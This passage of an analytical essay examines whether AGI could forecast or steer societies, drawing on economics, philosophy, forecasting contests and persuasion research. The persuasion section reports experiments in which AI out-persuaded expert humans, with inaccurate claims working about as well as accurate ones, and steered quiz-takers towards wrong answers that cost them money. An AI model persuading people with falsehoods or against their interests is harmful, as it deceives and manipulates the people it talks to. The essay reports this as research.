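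The critique applies to any reasoner that only projects past behaviour forward. Lucas wanted economists to model what people want and know, then work out how they would act under new rules. An AGI could do this too, probably with a more realistic picture of human psychology than economists have used. But it would still have little direct evidence of how firms behave under a permanent deduction until they had had one for some years.

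### Knowledge that no one holds in one place

In 1945 Hayek argued that no central authority could know enough to run an economy. Much of the useful knowledge is about particular times and places, such as which ship is about to leave half empty or which machine is standing idle. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, even if they don't know why the price rose.

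The socialist economist Oskar Lange thought that computers had made the argument against central planning obsolete. In 1967 he wrote that he would put the equations for a whole economy into a computer and have the answer in less than a second. Machine learning has revived the debate. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, quoted in *Why Machines Will Not Replace Entrepreneurs* (Van Den Hauwe, 2023), replies that machine learning might one day solve the equations and collect the data quickly enough. But he argues that without a market, people have no incentive to reveal what they know, or to create new knowledge by starting businesses and trying things out.

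Some of the scattered knowledge is already in writing. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi say that language models can do a remarkable amount to bring it together. A model could connect papers in a field office in Nebraska with statistics from Florida and national data held near Washington. They add that each source is already a simplification and that combining them will leave out still more.

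Other knowledge has never been written down because it is hard to put into words, such as how to stay upright on a bicycle. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. Outsiders can sometimes learn it by watching and practising. In the 1980s, engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita could not get a bread-making machine to knead dough properly. One of them, Ikuko Tanaka, trained with a hotel's head baker and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers then designed a machine that did the same. If workers agreed, an AGI with enough cameras could study millions of them this way.

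People also hide what they know. Soviet factory managers concealed spare capacity because planners responded to high output by raising the next year's target. Farrell and Shalizi recall that provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated harvests, and the central government took crops based on those figures. More than 30 million people starved. Elkus thinks that Vladimir Putin misjudged Ukraine in 2022 partly because everyone from his informants to his senior officers passed on what he wanted to hear. Better technology can expose some of these deceptions, since satellite images now make it possible to estimate a harvest without relying on officials' reports. But Farrell and Shalizi expect that if leaders start judging officials by AI-written reports, the officials will make sure the AI receives flattering documents.

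Some of the knowledge a planner needs does not exist yet. Many people don't know how much they would pay for a new product until they have to decide whether to buy it. An AGI could find out by offering the product at different prices and seeing how many people buy it, but it would then be using a market instead of replacing one.

There is good reason to doubt that even a superintelligence could run an economy well by giving orders, but it might still forecast one well. A planner has to decide how to use each ship and machine, while someone forecasting GDP needs only averages. An AGI could also use market prices, as human forecasters do.

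Van Den Hauwe goes further and says that machines will never replace entrepreneurs because AGI is impossible. He relies mostly on Landgrebe and Smith, but also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of searching for solutions is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Most of those problems have no pattern. The theorem also applies to human entrepreneurs' methods, so it can't explain why entrepreneurs succeed where machines would fail.

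### Knowing what to do and getting it done

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama disputes a suggestion by an engineer at a leading AI company that AGI could soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities. He replies that people already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more for water, workers at the water authority fear losing their jobs to automation, and businesses don't want anyone to dig up the streets. The finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. A superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles, he says, but "it will have no way of overcoming them".

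Fukuyama's point is about control. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a machine could understand a city's politics, whereas the argument from human limits is that it could not. "No way" is also too strong, because people have sometimes overcome these obstacles. When the engineer Ek Sonn Chan took over Phnom Penh's water authority in 1993, it was losing 72 percent of its water to leaks, theft and unmetered use, and fifteen years later it was losing about 6 percent. He installed meters, dismissed corrupt staff and cut off a general who had refused to pay and had held a gun to Ek's head. An AGI might have recommended the same steps, but it would have needed someone with Ek's authority and nerve to carry them out.

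### Ideas that nobody has had yet

Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), gave a short argument that no one can predict the future of a society:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No one can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore no one can predict the future course of history.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the second premise with the invention of the wheel. Suppose someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When asked what a wheel is, the predictor describes the rim, the spokes and the axle. That description is itself the invention, so there is nothing left to predict. Popper meant his argument to cover calculating machines as well as scientists, and held that no predictor can work out its own future results before it reaches them.

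A superintelligence could partly escape this limit, because it might have our ideas before we do. A chemistry teacher can predict much of what her pupils will know by the summer because she already knows it. Similarly, a superintelligence that observed human science without taking part could predict many human discoveries. It would be less sure of their dates, which can depend on chance. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 because a mould happened to contaminate one of his dishes. It also could not predict discoveries that depend on new experiments until somebody did those experiments.

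But the machine would keep the advantage only until it published its ideas or used them to build things. After that, the future would depend on what it thought of next, and it could not know that without having already thought of it. Popper's limit applies to every reasoner, but only for ideas that reasoner has not yet had.

People can sometimes predict the pace of progress without knowing what the new ideas will be, which also weakens the argument. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that a single chip would hold about 65,000 components by 1975, a thousandfold increase. He was roughly right, though he could not have described the designs that made the increase possible.

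### Possibilities missing from the list

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard theory of rational choice in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A decision-maker lists every way the world might be, gives each a probability, works out what each action would lead to, and chooses the action with the best average result.

In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl and risk the other five, break it into a saucer and have a saucer to wash, or throw it away. If washing a saucer is as bad as losing a tenth of an egg, and the chance that the sixth egg is rotten is *q*, the average loss in eggs is 5*q* for the bowl, 0.1 for the saucer and 1 − *q* for throwing the egg away. The bowl is therefore best when *q* is below 2 percent, the saucer between 2 and 90 percent, and throwing the egg away above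 90 percent.

Savage called a situation like this a small world. The theory works there because the list is complete. He thought that it would be ridiculous to apply the theory to life as a whole, and that nobody could plan even a picnic this way. In 2019 a restaurant owner deciding whether to open a second branch would probably have considered rents, rivals and a recession, but not a government order to close every restaurant in the country.

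The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that outside small worlds, simple rules can beat methods designed to find the best answer. In 1999 he, Jean Czerlinski and Daniel Goldstein tested this on 20 prediction problems, such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. One method, multiple regression, weights every clue and adds them up. The simple rule, called "take the best", goes through the clues from most to least reliable and uses only the first one that distinguishes the two schools.

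| Method | Clues used on average | Correct on the data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Take the best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |

Regression did worse on new data because it had fitted its weights to chance patterns in the old data. The simple rule did not use most of the clues, so most of those patterns did not affect it.

Gigerenzer's results are a useful warning against complicated models, but they don't give people an advantage over machines, which could also use "take the best" wherever that rule works. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018) found that methods which use all the clues, but don't fully trust the fitted weights, usually do better than both simple rules and methods that trust the weights fully. Gigerenzer's results matter more as evidence of how much room there is to improve predictions. If two or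 three clues contain nearly everything that anyone can learn from the data, a superintelligence has little to add. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) estimated that a standard method for dividing money among 25 investments would need about 3,000 months of data to do better than splitting it equally. That is 250 years, and no stock market has stayed the same for that long.

A forecaster can prepare for surprises without knowing what they will be. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how likely a surprise is. Suppose an insurer has received 1,000 claims, and 30 of them are each the only one of their kind. The chance that the next claim will be of an entirely new kind is then about 30 in 1,000, or 3 percent, and the insurer can set money aside for it. But the estimate is reliable only if the conditions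 that produced the earlier claims continue, so it would not have prepared an insurer for the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020.

An AGI that knew more history could list more possibilities than a person. Its list would still be incomplete, because any reasoner inside the world is much smaller than the world.

### Are people unpredictable in principle?

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, argues that nobody can predict complex human behaviour precisely, even in principle. She draws on research that treats people as complex systems that always change through their dealings with others. On this view, a person doesn't have a fixed character that a machine could discover with enough data, so a machine that sorts people into types imposes order on something ambiguous.

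If prediction has to be precise, she is probably right, and her conclusion would apply to human judges of character as well as machines. But forecasts can be useful without being precise. Weaver's life insurer could not predict which customers would die, but it still made money. Her argument is strongest against a company that claims to know what a particular job applicant will do.

Birhane also warns that predictions about people can cause the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank classes someone as a bad risk and charges a higher rate of interest, the loan becomes harder to repay. If the borrower then defaults, the bank counts its prediction as correct. High accuracy may therefore partly reflect the bank's own effect on its customers, and a more intelligent program trained on the same records would have the same problem. The bank could separate this effect from real predictive accuracy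 by charging some randomly chosen customers the normal rate. Birhane's main concern is whom the mistakes harm, and she finds that they do the most harm to people at the margins of society.

### Forecasters inside the society they forecast

Farrell and Shalizi describe AI as a social technology, like markets and bureaucracies, and reject the idea that an AGI would be a separate mind studying society from outside. These technologies let huge numbers of people coordinate by reducing complicated things to simpler ones. A price summarises the conditions of production, a census category summarises a household, and a language model summarises an enormous body of text. Each summary leaves something out, and people often fight over what it leaves out because some gain and others lose.

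They expect AI to leave out what is rare or new, since engineers train statistical models to do well on average. An official who meets a strange case can use it to rethink what the policy means, while an automated system may apply its existing categories with misplaced confidence. This is a fair description of many systems that sort applications, but it is less clearly true of language models, which can at least describe what is strange about a case. Human officials also force odd cases into familiar categories.

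Farrell and Shalizi's point about goals would apply to a machine of any ability. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, an American agency, had to balance immediate help for the unemployed against spending that would revive the economy. Officials could learn from better forecasts what each choice would lead to, but people would still have to decide through politics how much weight to give each aim.

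Simon DeDeo, a complexity scientist, wrote in 2017 that anyone who predicts a society with a machine's help is also taking part in it. This would be especially true of AGIs, which would trade, negotiate and give advice. A model of the economy would therefore have to include them, and Hayek held that no mind can fully explain another as complex as itself. Much simpler programs have already caused surprises. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss within roughly half an hour, as trading programs reacted to one another.

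The effect would depend partly on how many forecasters there were. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* models a market in which traders bet on an outcome that the market's forecast affects. If each trader is small, the market settles close to a forecast that comes true when published. A single AGI whose forecasts everyone followed would have much more power to choose the outcome.

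More capable participants could sometimes make a society easier to predict. In 1997 the economist Richard Thaler ran a contest in the *Financial Times*. Readers chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to two thirds of the average. The average cannot be above 100, so no one should choose more than 67. If everyone realises this, no one should choose more than 45, and so on down to almost 0. The readers' average was 18.91, so the winning number was 13. AGIs that knew they were playing only each other would probably all choose a number at or near 0. A contest with both people and AGIs would be harder to predict, because the result would depend on how many of each there were and what they expected of each other.

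In conflicts, AGIs would probably make prediction harder. People fall into predictable patterns when they try to behave randomly, as Hagelbarger's machine showed. An AGI in Holmes's position would use a random-number generator, and even a much more intelligent Moriarty could not predict its choice.

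## Whether humans are already near the ceiling in social prediction

Knowing that societies are hard to predict, partly because people react to forecasts, is not enough to work out how much better than human forecasters anyone could do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think there is little room for improvement in some important fields. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI far surpasses people at chess, where human limitations matter a great deal, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like that. They think many other tasks have a high irreducible error, meaning the error that remains for the best possible forecaster with the available information, and that human performance is "essentially near that limit".

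They made two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Researchers usually measure forecasting accuracy with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. If the true probability of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is

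*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The irreducible error is *p*(1 − *p*), and the forecaster adds (*q* − *p*)². If an event's true probability is 0.7, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 0.6 scores 0.22. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the best human teams to add very little error of their own.

The "true probability" here is the best estimate anyone could make from the available information, so it changes when the information does. Someone who has seen a reliable private poll might rightly give a candidate a 0.9 chance of winning when everyone else should say 0.7. An AI could therefore predict better than people by reasoning better from the same evidence, or by using evidence they never read.

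### Is the human level special?

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to surpass people within years, agrees with the essay that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. It doubts that there is a single human level, because the most skilled person in a village will usually lose to the most skilled person in a city of a million. Someone looking for the upper limit of forecasting would have pointed to professional pundits in 1980, to individual superforecasters (the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments) in 2010, and to teams of superforecasters in 2020. Evolution also did not select humans to make the most accurate probability forecasts possible.

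The history is a good reason to doubt any claim that the current champions have reached the limit. But it doesn't show how far away the limit is, since the improvements may be getting smaller as they approach it. The argument from evolution has a gap too. It would be a strange coincidence if human minds had stopped developing exactly at the limit of a very demanding task, but people could reach a low limit without any coincidence. Most children can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and evolution did not prepare them for that either. The AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, and that there may not be very much room left for improvement in forecasting.

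### Two older experiments

The sociologist Matthew Salganik helped run two large experiments that people often cite as evidence of a ceiling. In one, the Fragile Families Challenge, which he and many colleagues published in 2020, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict how the lives of American children and their families would turn out. The data came from a study that had followed 4,242 families since the children were born, mostly in large cities around 2000. Teams received nearly 13,000 variables about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine, along with six outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families. They had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. The outcomes included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job.

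Many teams used complicated machine-learning methods. For grades and for material hardship, such as being unable to pay the bills, the best entry had about 20 percent less squared error than predicting the average for everybody. For the other four outcomes, the reduction was only about 5 percent. A simple regression with four variables, three about the mother and one about the child or family at age nine, did almost as well as the winners.

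Better methods therefore helped little with these data, but the result is much weaker evidence about what better data could do. The data had three times as many variables as families, so chance patterns could easily hide a real but subtle one. Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families and attributed the failure both to this difficulty in learning and to events that the earlier data could not contain. If a carer lost her job because her employer went bankrupt when the child was fourteen, no survey at age nine could have recorded it. The best programs in the Challenge were not very good, but the Challenge didn't compare them with people, so it can't show that people are as good as machines at such predictions.

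Salganik's earlier experiment, Music Lab, comes closer to measuring irreducible error. He, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 visitors, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The experimenters randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

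The eight worlds produced different hits. The song "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th among visitors who chose without seeing the counts, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. A song in the top five among the independent visitors had only about a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a given world.

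Before the site opened, nothing distinguished one world from another, so any forecaster, even a superintelligence, could only have made the same prediction for all eight. That prediction would have been badly wrong about "Lockdown" in at least one of them. This is good evidence that forecasts of cultural success have a large irreducible error when people copy one another, but it doesn't show that people are close to the limit, because the experiment didn't ask anyone to make a forecast. A skilled forecaster might have judged the songs' appeal much better than an ordinary listener, and anyone could have improved the forecast after seeing the first few hundred downloads. The limit also depended on the design of the site. When the experimenters listed the songs in order of popularity, visitors copied one another more and the worlds diverged further.

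### AI forecasters catch up

Superforecasters were still clearly ahead of AI in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which AI systems and people estimate the probabilities of future events. In its report *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 and projected that AI would close it in November 2026, give or take about a year. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already presented a system whose results on the same test were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'.

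The Forecasting Research Institute itself announced parity in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model combine them. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 percent of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, though for them the figure was only about 15 percent.

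ForecastBench has two kinds of question. A program writes the "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. AI had matched superforecasters on these by May. The "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often concern one-off events that call for judgement. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these too, but the institute does not treat the margin as conclusive.

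People have also competed against AI directly. In February Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. That spring it pooled the forecasts of ten professionals and, separately, those of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots, then compared the two on 99 questions that both groups had answered. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, up from −20 in the previous contest, in 2025. The professionals gave the better forecast on 64 percent of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by a larger margin. Nine of the ten professionals individually finished above every bot.

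The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15 percent chance of winning the summer Cup, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that when the summer contest ended on 5 September, AI systems had taken first, second and fifth place, and people third and fourth.

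The bots succeed partly because they read more. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen writes that its system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He thinks it can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He still thinks AI lacks the judgement people get from living, but he now sees that judgement as less important to forecasting, because people often rely on it when a proper analysis would take too long.

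### Objections to the parity claim

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the matter. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and have not taken part since. They worked mostly alone and hardly revised their answers, although experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. The newest AI systems answered entirely different questions, so the institute that runs ForecastBench has to estimate how hard each set was to compare the scores. It accepts that this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

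These are fair criticisms of ForecastBench, but they do not explain the Metaculus result, where professionals and bots answered the same questions in the same months. However, Metaculus only pooled the professionals' individual forecasts afterwards, so the contest does not show how well they would have done working as a team, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Good Judgment cites Metaculus as reporting that its professionals had always won by a large margin, but this was no longer true after the spring of 2026.

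Its other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that systems on ForecastBench can see the market price for market questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and a system that copied the price would look like a good forecaster. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, compared 527 human and AI entrants with the prices they had been given. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better by more than chance could explain. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest.

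The AI systems and the superforecasters may forecast about equally well partly because both stay close to the same market prices. Good Judgment cites interest-rate decisions by the American central bank, where an AI system tested by the Financial Times matched the market but, by its own account, relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100 percent, while the market put it in the low 90s and the AI's forecast fell below 90 percent for a time. The bank did cut rates, but this is weak evidence that the superforecasters were better, since a cut was the likely outcome in all three forecasts.

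### Why parity does not decide the matter

AI will match people at social prediction whether they are near the ceiling or far below it, but it will keep improving after that only if they are far below it. The results of 2026 fit both possibilities, and only later results can distinguish between them.

Seeing what happens afterwards takes a lot of questions. Suppose again that every event has a true probability of 0.7, and that a perfect forecaster competes with one who always says 0.6. When the event happens, the perfect forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07. When it doesn't, the perfect forecaster's score is *worse* by 0.13. The average lead is

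0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

but the lead on a single question typically varies by about 0.092 around that average. Over *n* independent questions the standard error, which measures how much luck affects the average, is 0.092/√*n*. For a lead of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, the usual threshold for a clear result, *n* has to be about 340.

A Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions, and over that many questions like these, the forecaster who always says 0.6 would beat the perfect one about 22 percent of the time. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is likely to be both good and lucky. Only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were still there partway through the summer Cup. Real questions are also rarely independent, because a single war or market crash can settle several at once, so a real contest would need even more questions to separate skill from luck.

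The number of questions needed grows quickly as the difference between the forecasters shrinks. If the second forecaster says 0.65 instead of 0.6, it takes over 1,300 questions to get a clear result. A superintelligence could therefore have a small remaining advantage that takes years to detect.

(Betting profits might seem to be better evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But he told Alexander that he could not repeat this on a larger scale, because there was only so much easy money and his AI had already taken it. A bot can make money by finding hundreds of neglected markets each week, without judging any of them better than a skilled person would have done given the time.)

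### Estimates of the remaining room

A 2010 study suggested that little room remains to improve social prediction. Duncan Watts of the Music Lab experiment, Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and David Pennock compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The markets' typical error was only 3 percent smaller for American football games and 6 percent smaller for films' box-office takings. The football model used only which team was playing at home and how often each had won. Reeves has since argued that such models may already be close to the limit, and that AI forecasters will stop improving near the human level.

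In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies to Reeves and puts the chance that AI will become far better than people at forecasting at about 70 percent. Sports leagues try to keep games uncertain, for example by capping what teams can spend on players, because nobody would watch a sport with obvious winners, but politics has no such rules. The best forecasters of football beat someone who always says 50 percent by 0.04 Brier points, while professionals on Metaculus beat a similar baseline by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. Football is therefore a poor guide to politics, though part of the difference may come from easy political questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

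He then estimates how good AI might become if it improved on people by as much as earlier advances did. He uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, a professional forecaster 35 and a perfect one 100:

- If AI improves on people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it will reach 56.
- If the gain is as large as the lead of Samotsvety, a team of exceptional forecasters, over ordinary superforecasters, AI will reach 65.
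- If AI pulls as far ahead as chess programs have, it will reach 85. (The best programs can now beat top players after giving up more than two pawns.)

Alexander illustrates these scores with a prediction market that gives a 50 percent chance to an event that will happen. An AI with a score of 56 would give the event a 54 percent chance on average, and one with a score of 85 would give it 62 percent. If these AIs are well calibrated, so that events they give a 60 percent chance happen 60 percent of the time, their Brier scores would be 0.23 and 0.19 on questions where the market scores 0.25. The smaller gain is about as large as the lead superforecasters had over GPT-4.5.

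Alexander's estimates are, as he says, guesses by analogy, and he assumes that AI will improve by some familiar amount instead of showing that it can. But they help clarify what a high ceiling might mean. Even in his most optimistic estimate, the AI is 38 percentage points short of certainty about something that will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about the ceiling and still be right that most of the uncertainty in politics will remain.

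### Questions the tests leave out

Most questions in the 2026 forecasting contests are about whether a well-defined event will happen within a few months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers skew towards the shortest time spans. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes four areas where nobody yet knows how well AI does.

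About a year earlier, the institute had tested AI systems on conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand what the condition meant. The institute's staff expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

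Causal forecasting is harder still. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election, so a conditional forecast could correctly link their victory to a bad economy even if they had done nothing to cause it. A bot could try to separate causation from correlation by making conditional forecasts for hundreds of combinations of circumstances, which would exhaust a human forecaster. But nobody can check the answer, because only one party wins each election. The institute's researchers have turned to Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival civilisations, because they can go back to a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

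The best human and artificial forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. Alexander lists this forecast among their failures. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when a field changes as fast as AI has. These underestimates could also reflect a single mistake, since all the forecasts depended on the same trend.

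Long-range forecasts take too long to check. Alexander knows of one encouraging study of forecasts made twenty-five years ahead, but all the forecasters in it were human. An AI can at least be quick and consistent. When he asked for the probability that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040, two bots gave estimates of 7 and 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. Their agreement shows that the bots reason much as she does, but all three estimates could be wrong.

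A bot's success in the Metaculus Cup is weak evidence of how well it would estimate the effect of the 2025 tax law on GDP in 2034, because that question is both causal and long-range.

### Persuasion

Research on persuasion is more advanced, because an experimenter can measure the result in minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total, that compared AI with increasingly skilled people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

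| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them in advance and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they spent about eight hours practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their average improved slightly, but the change could have been due to chance. The highest of the experimenters' 318 estimates of individual persuaders' ability was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

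These figures would have looked like a ceiling if nobody had tested an AI. Champions with years of training did only a few points better than the best amateurs, and coaching hardly helped. The AI Futures Project's argument about villages and cities predicts this kind of mistake.

The AI's advantage came mostly from its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the experimenters made it write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. In written conversation, the best humans were therefore limited by how fast they could recall and type facts, which is an agent-relative limit. That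 the AI argued no better than they did at equal speed gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human skill.

After five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a fundraising firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the human persuaders gave about 7 pence more, and people who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

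Narayanan and Kapoor, however, wrote about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. People sacrifice nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and someone who gives 21 pence to a children's charity probably approves of doing so. An experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) comes closer to testing this. They paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a human or language model tried to steer them towards particular answers. The model was more persuasive than the human persuaders, even when the answers it recommended were wrong and cost the quiz-takers money.

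But the human persuaders in that study were online workers with a cash incentive, not trained professionals, and the quiz-takers did not know they were acting against their interest. The prediction already looks doubtful if it covers people whom a persuader has deceived, but neither experiment tests whether people can be persuaded to do something they know will harm them. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not test teams, and five debaters who shared the research and typing might have made as many claims as the AI.

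### Results that would settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about forecasting if AI keeps improving at other difficult tasks but its forecasts level off at about the accuracy of the best human teams. The evidence would be stronger if companies using different methods all reached the same plateau on questions with no market price to copy, because a plateau in only one company's systems could just reflect how it trained them.

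The essay's prediction about forecasting will be wrong if AI forecasters beat experienced human teams, working with their usual tools, over several hundred new questions. Neither the essay nor its critics specify how large a lead would be meaningful. A lead of 0.02 Brier points was enough for people to regard superforecasters as better than GPT-4.5, so an AI lead of that size should also count. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to the essay, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. The evidence from 2026 does not show that the forecasting prediction has already been falsified. Alexander expects the answer to be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

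To test persuasion, an experimenter could pay participants a substantial sum, tell them truthfully which choice would let them keep it, and have an AI and experienced salespeople try to talk them into the other choice. The experimenter would then have to return the money to anyone who lost it.

It may also be possible to measure the ceiling directly. Researchers could restart the same saved game of Freeciv a thousand times and count how often each side wins, which gives a good estimate of the true probability. They could then estimate the irreducible error and compare it with the error of any forecaster, human or artificial. The Music Lab experiment did something similar with real people in eight separate "worlds", but only for the popularity of songs, and elections can't be rerun this way.

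## Whether skill in logic carries over to messy tasks

According to the argument from poor transfer, an AGI's strength in logical reasoning will not carry over to messy social settings, where success depends on something else. A task is messy if it has unclear goals, hidden information, other agents or no quick check of success. AI systems that forecast about as well as superforecasters and out-persuade champion debaters already count against the argument. But forecasting questions have clear answers and the debates lasted about 15 minutes, so these tasks are less messy than running a shop or a research project.

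### Machines that reasoned from logic

From the 1950s to the 1980s, most AI researchers worked on what is now called symbolic AI. They wrote facts and rules in a formal language, and a program derived further statements from them. These programs reasoned logically but coped badly outside tidy settings. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified one reason, which they named the frame problem.

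Suppose a robot's list of facts includes the position of a cup and the colour of a wall, and the robot moves the cup. A person takes it for granted that the wall is still the same colour. The program can't conclude this unless somebody has added a statement that moving a cup leaves the colour of walls unchanged. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, the programmers might need nearly 100,000 such statements. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to replace them with about one rule for each fact:

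fact holds afterwards = the action makes it true, or it held before and the action does not make it false

This largely solved the problem as a matter of logic, but a machine still had no way to tell which facts were worth considering. Dennett illustrated the difficulty in 1984 with a story about a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers then build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still deducing trivial consequences, for example that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls.

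The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted trouble of this kind. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that people handle everyday situations with skills they acquire by having bodies and living among others, and that nobody can turn these skills into rules. Following a rule requires judging when it applies, and a rule for making that judgement would need another rule. He was right about the programs of his time. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, collected millions of hand-written statements of common sense but did not produce a machine that had it. Dreyfus was more hopeful about neural networks, which learn from examples, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had human needs and a human body.

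### Text first, logic second

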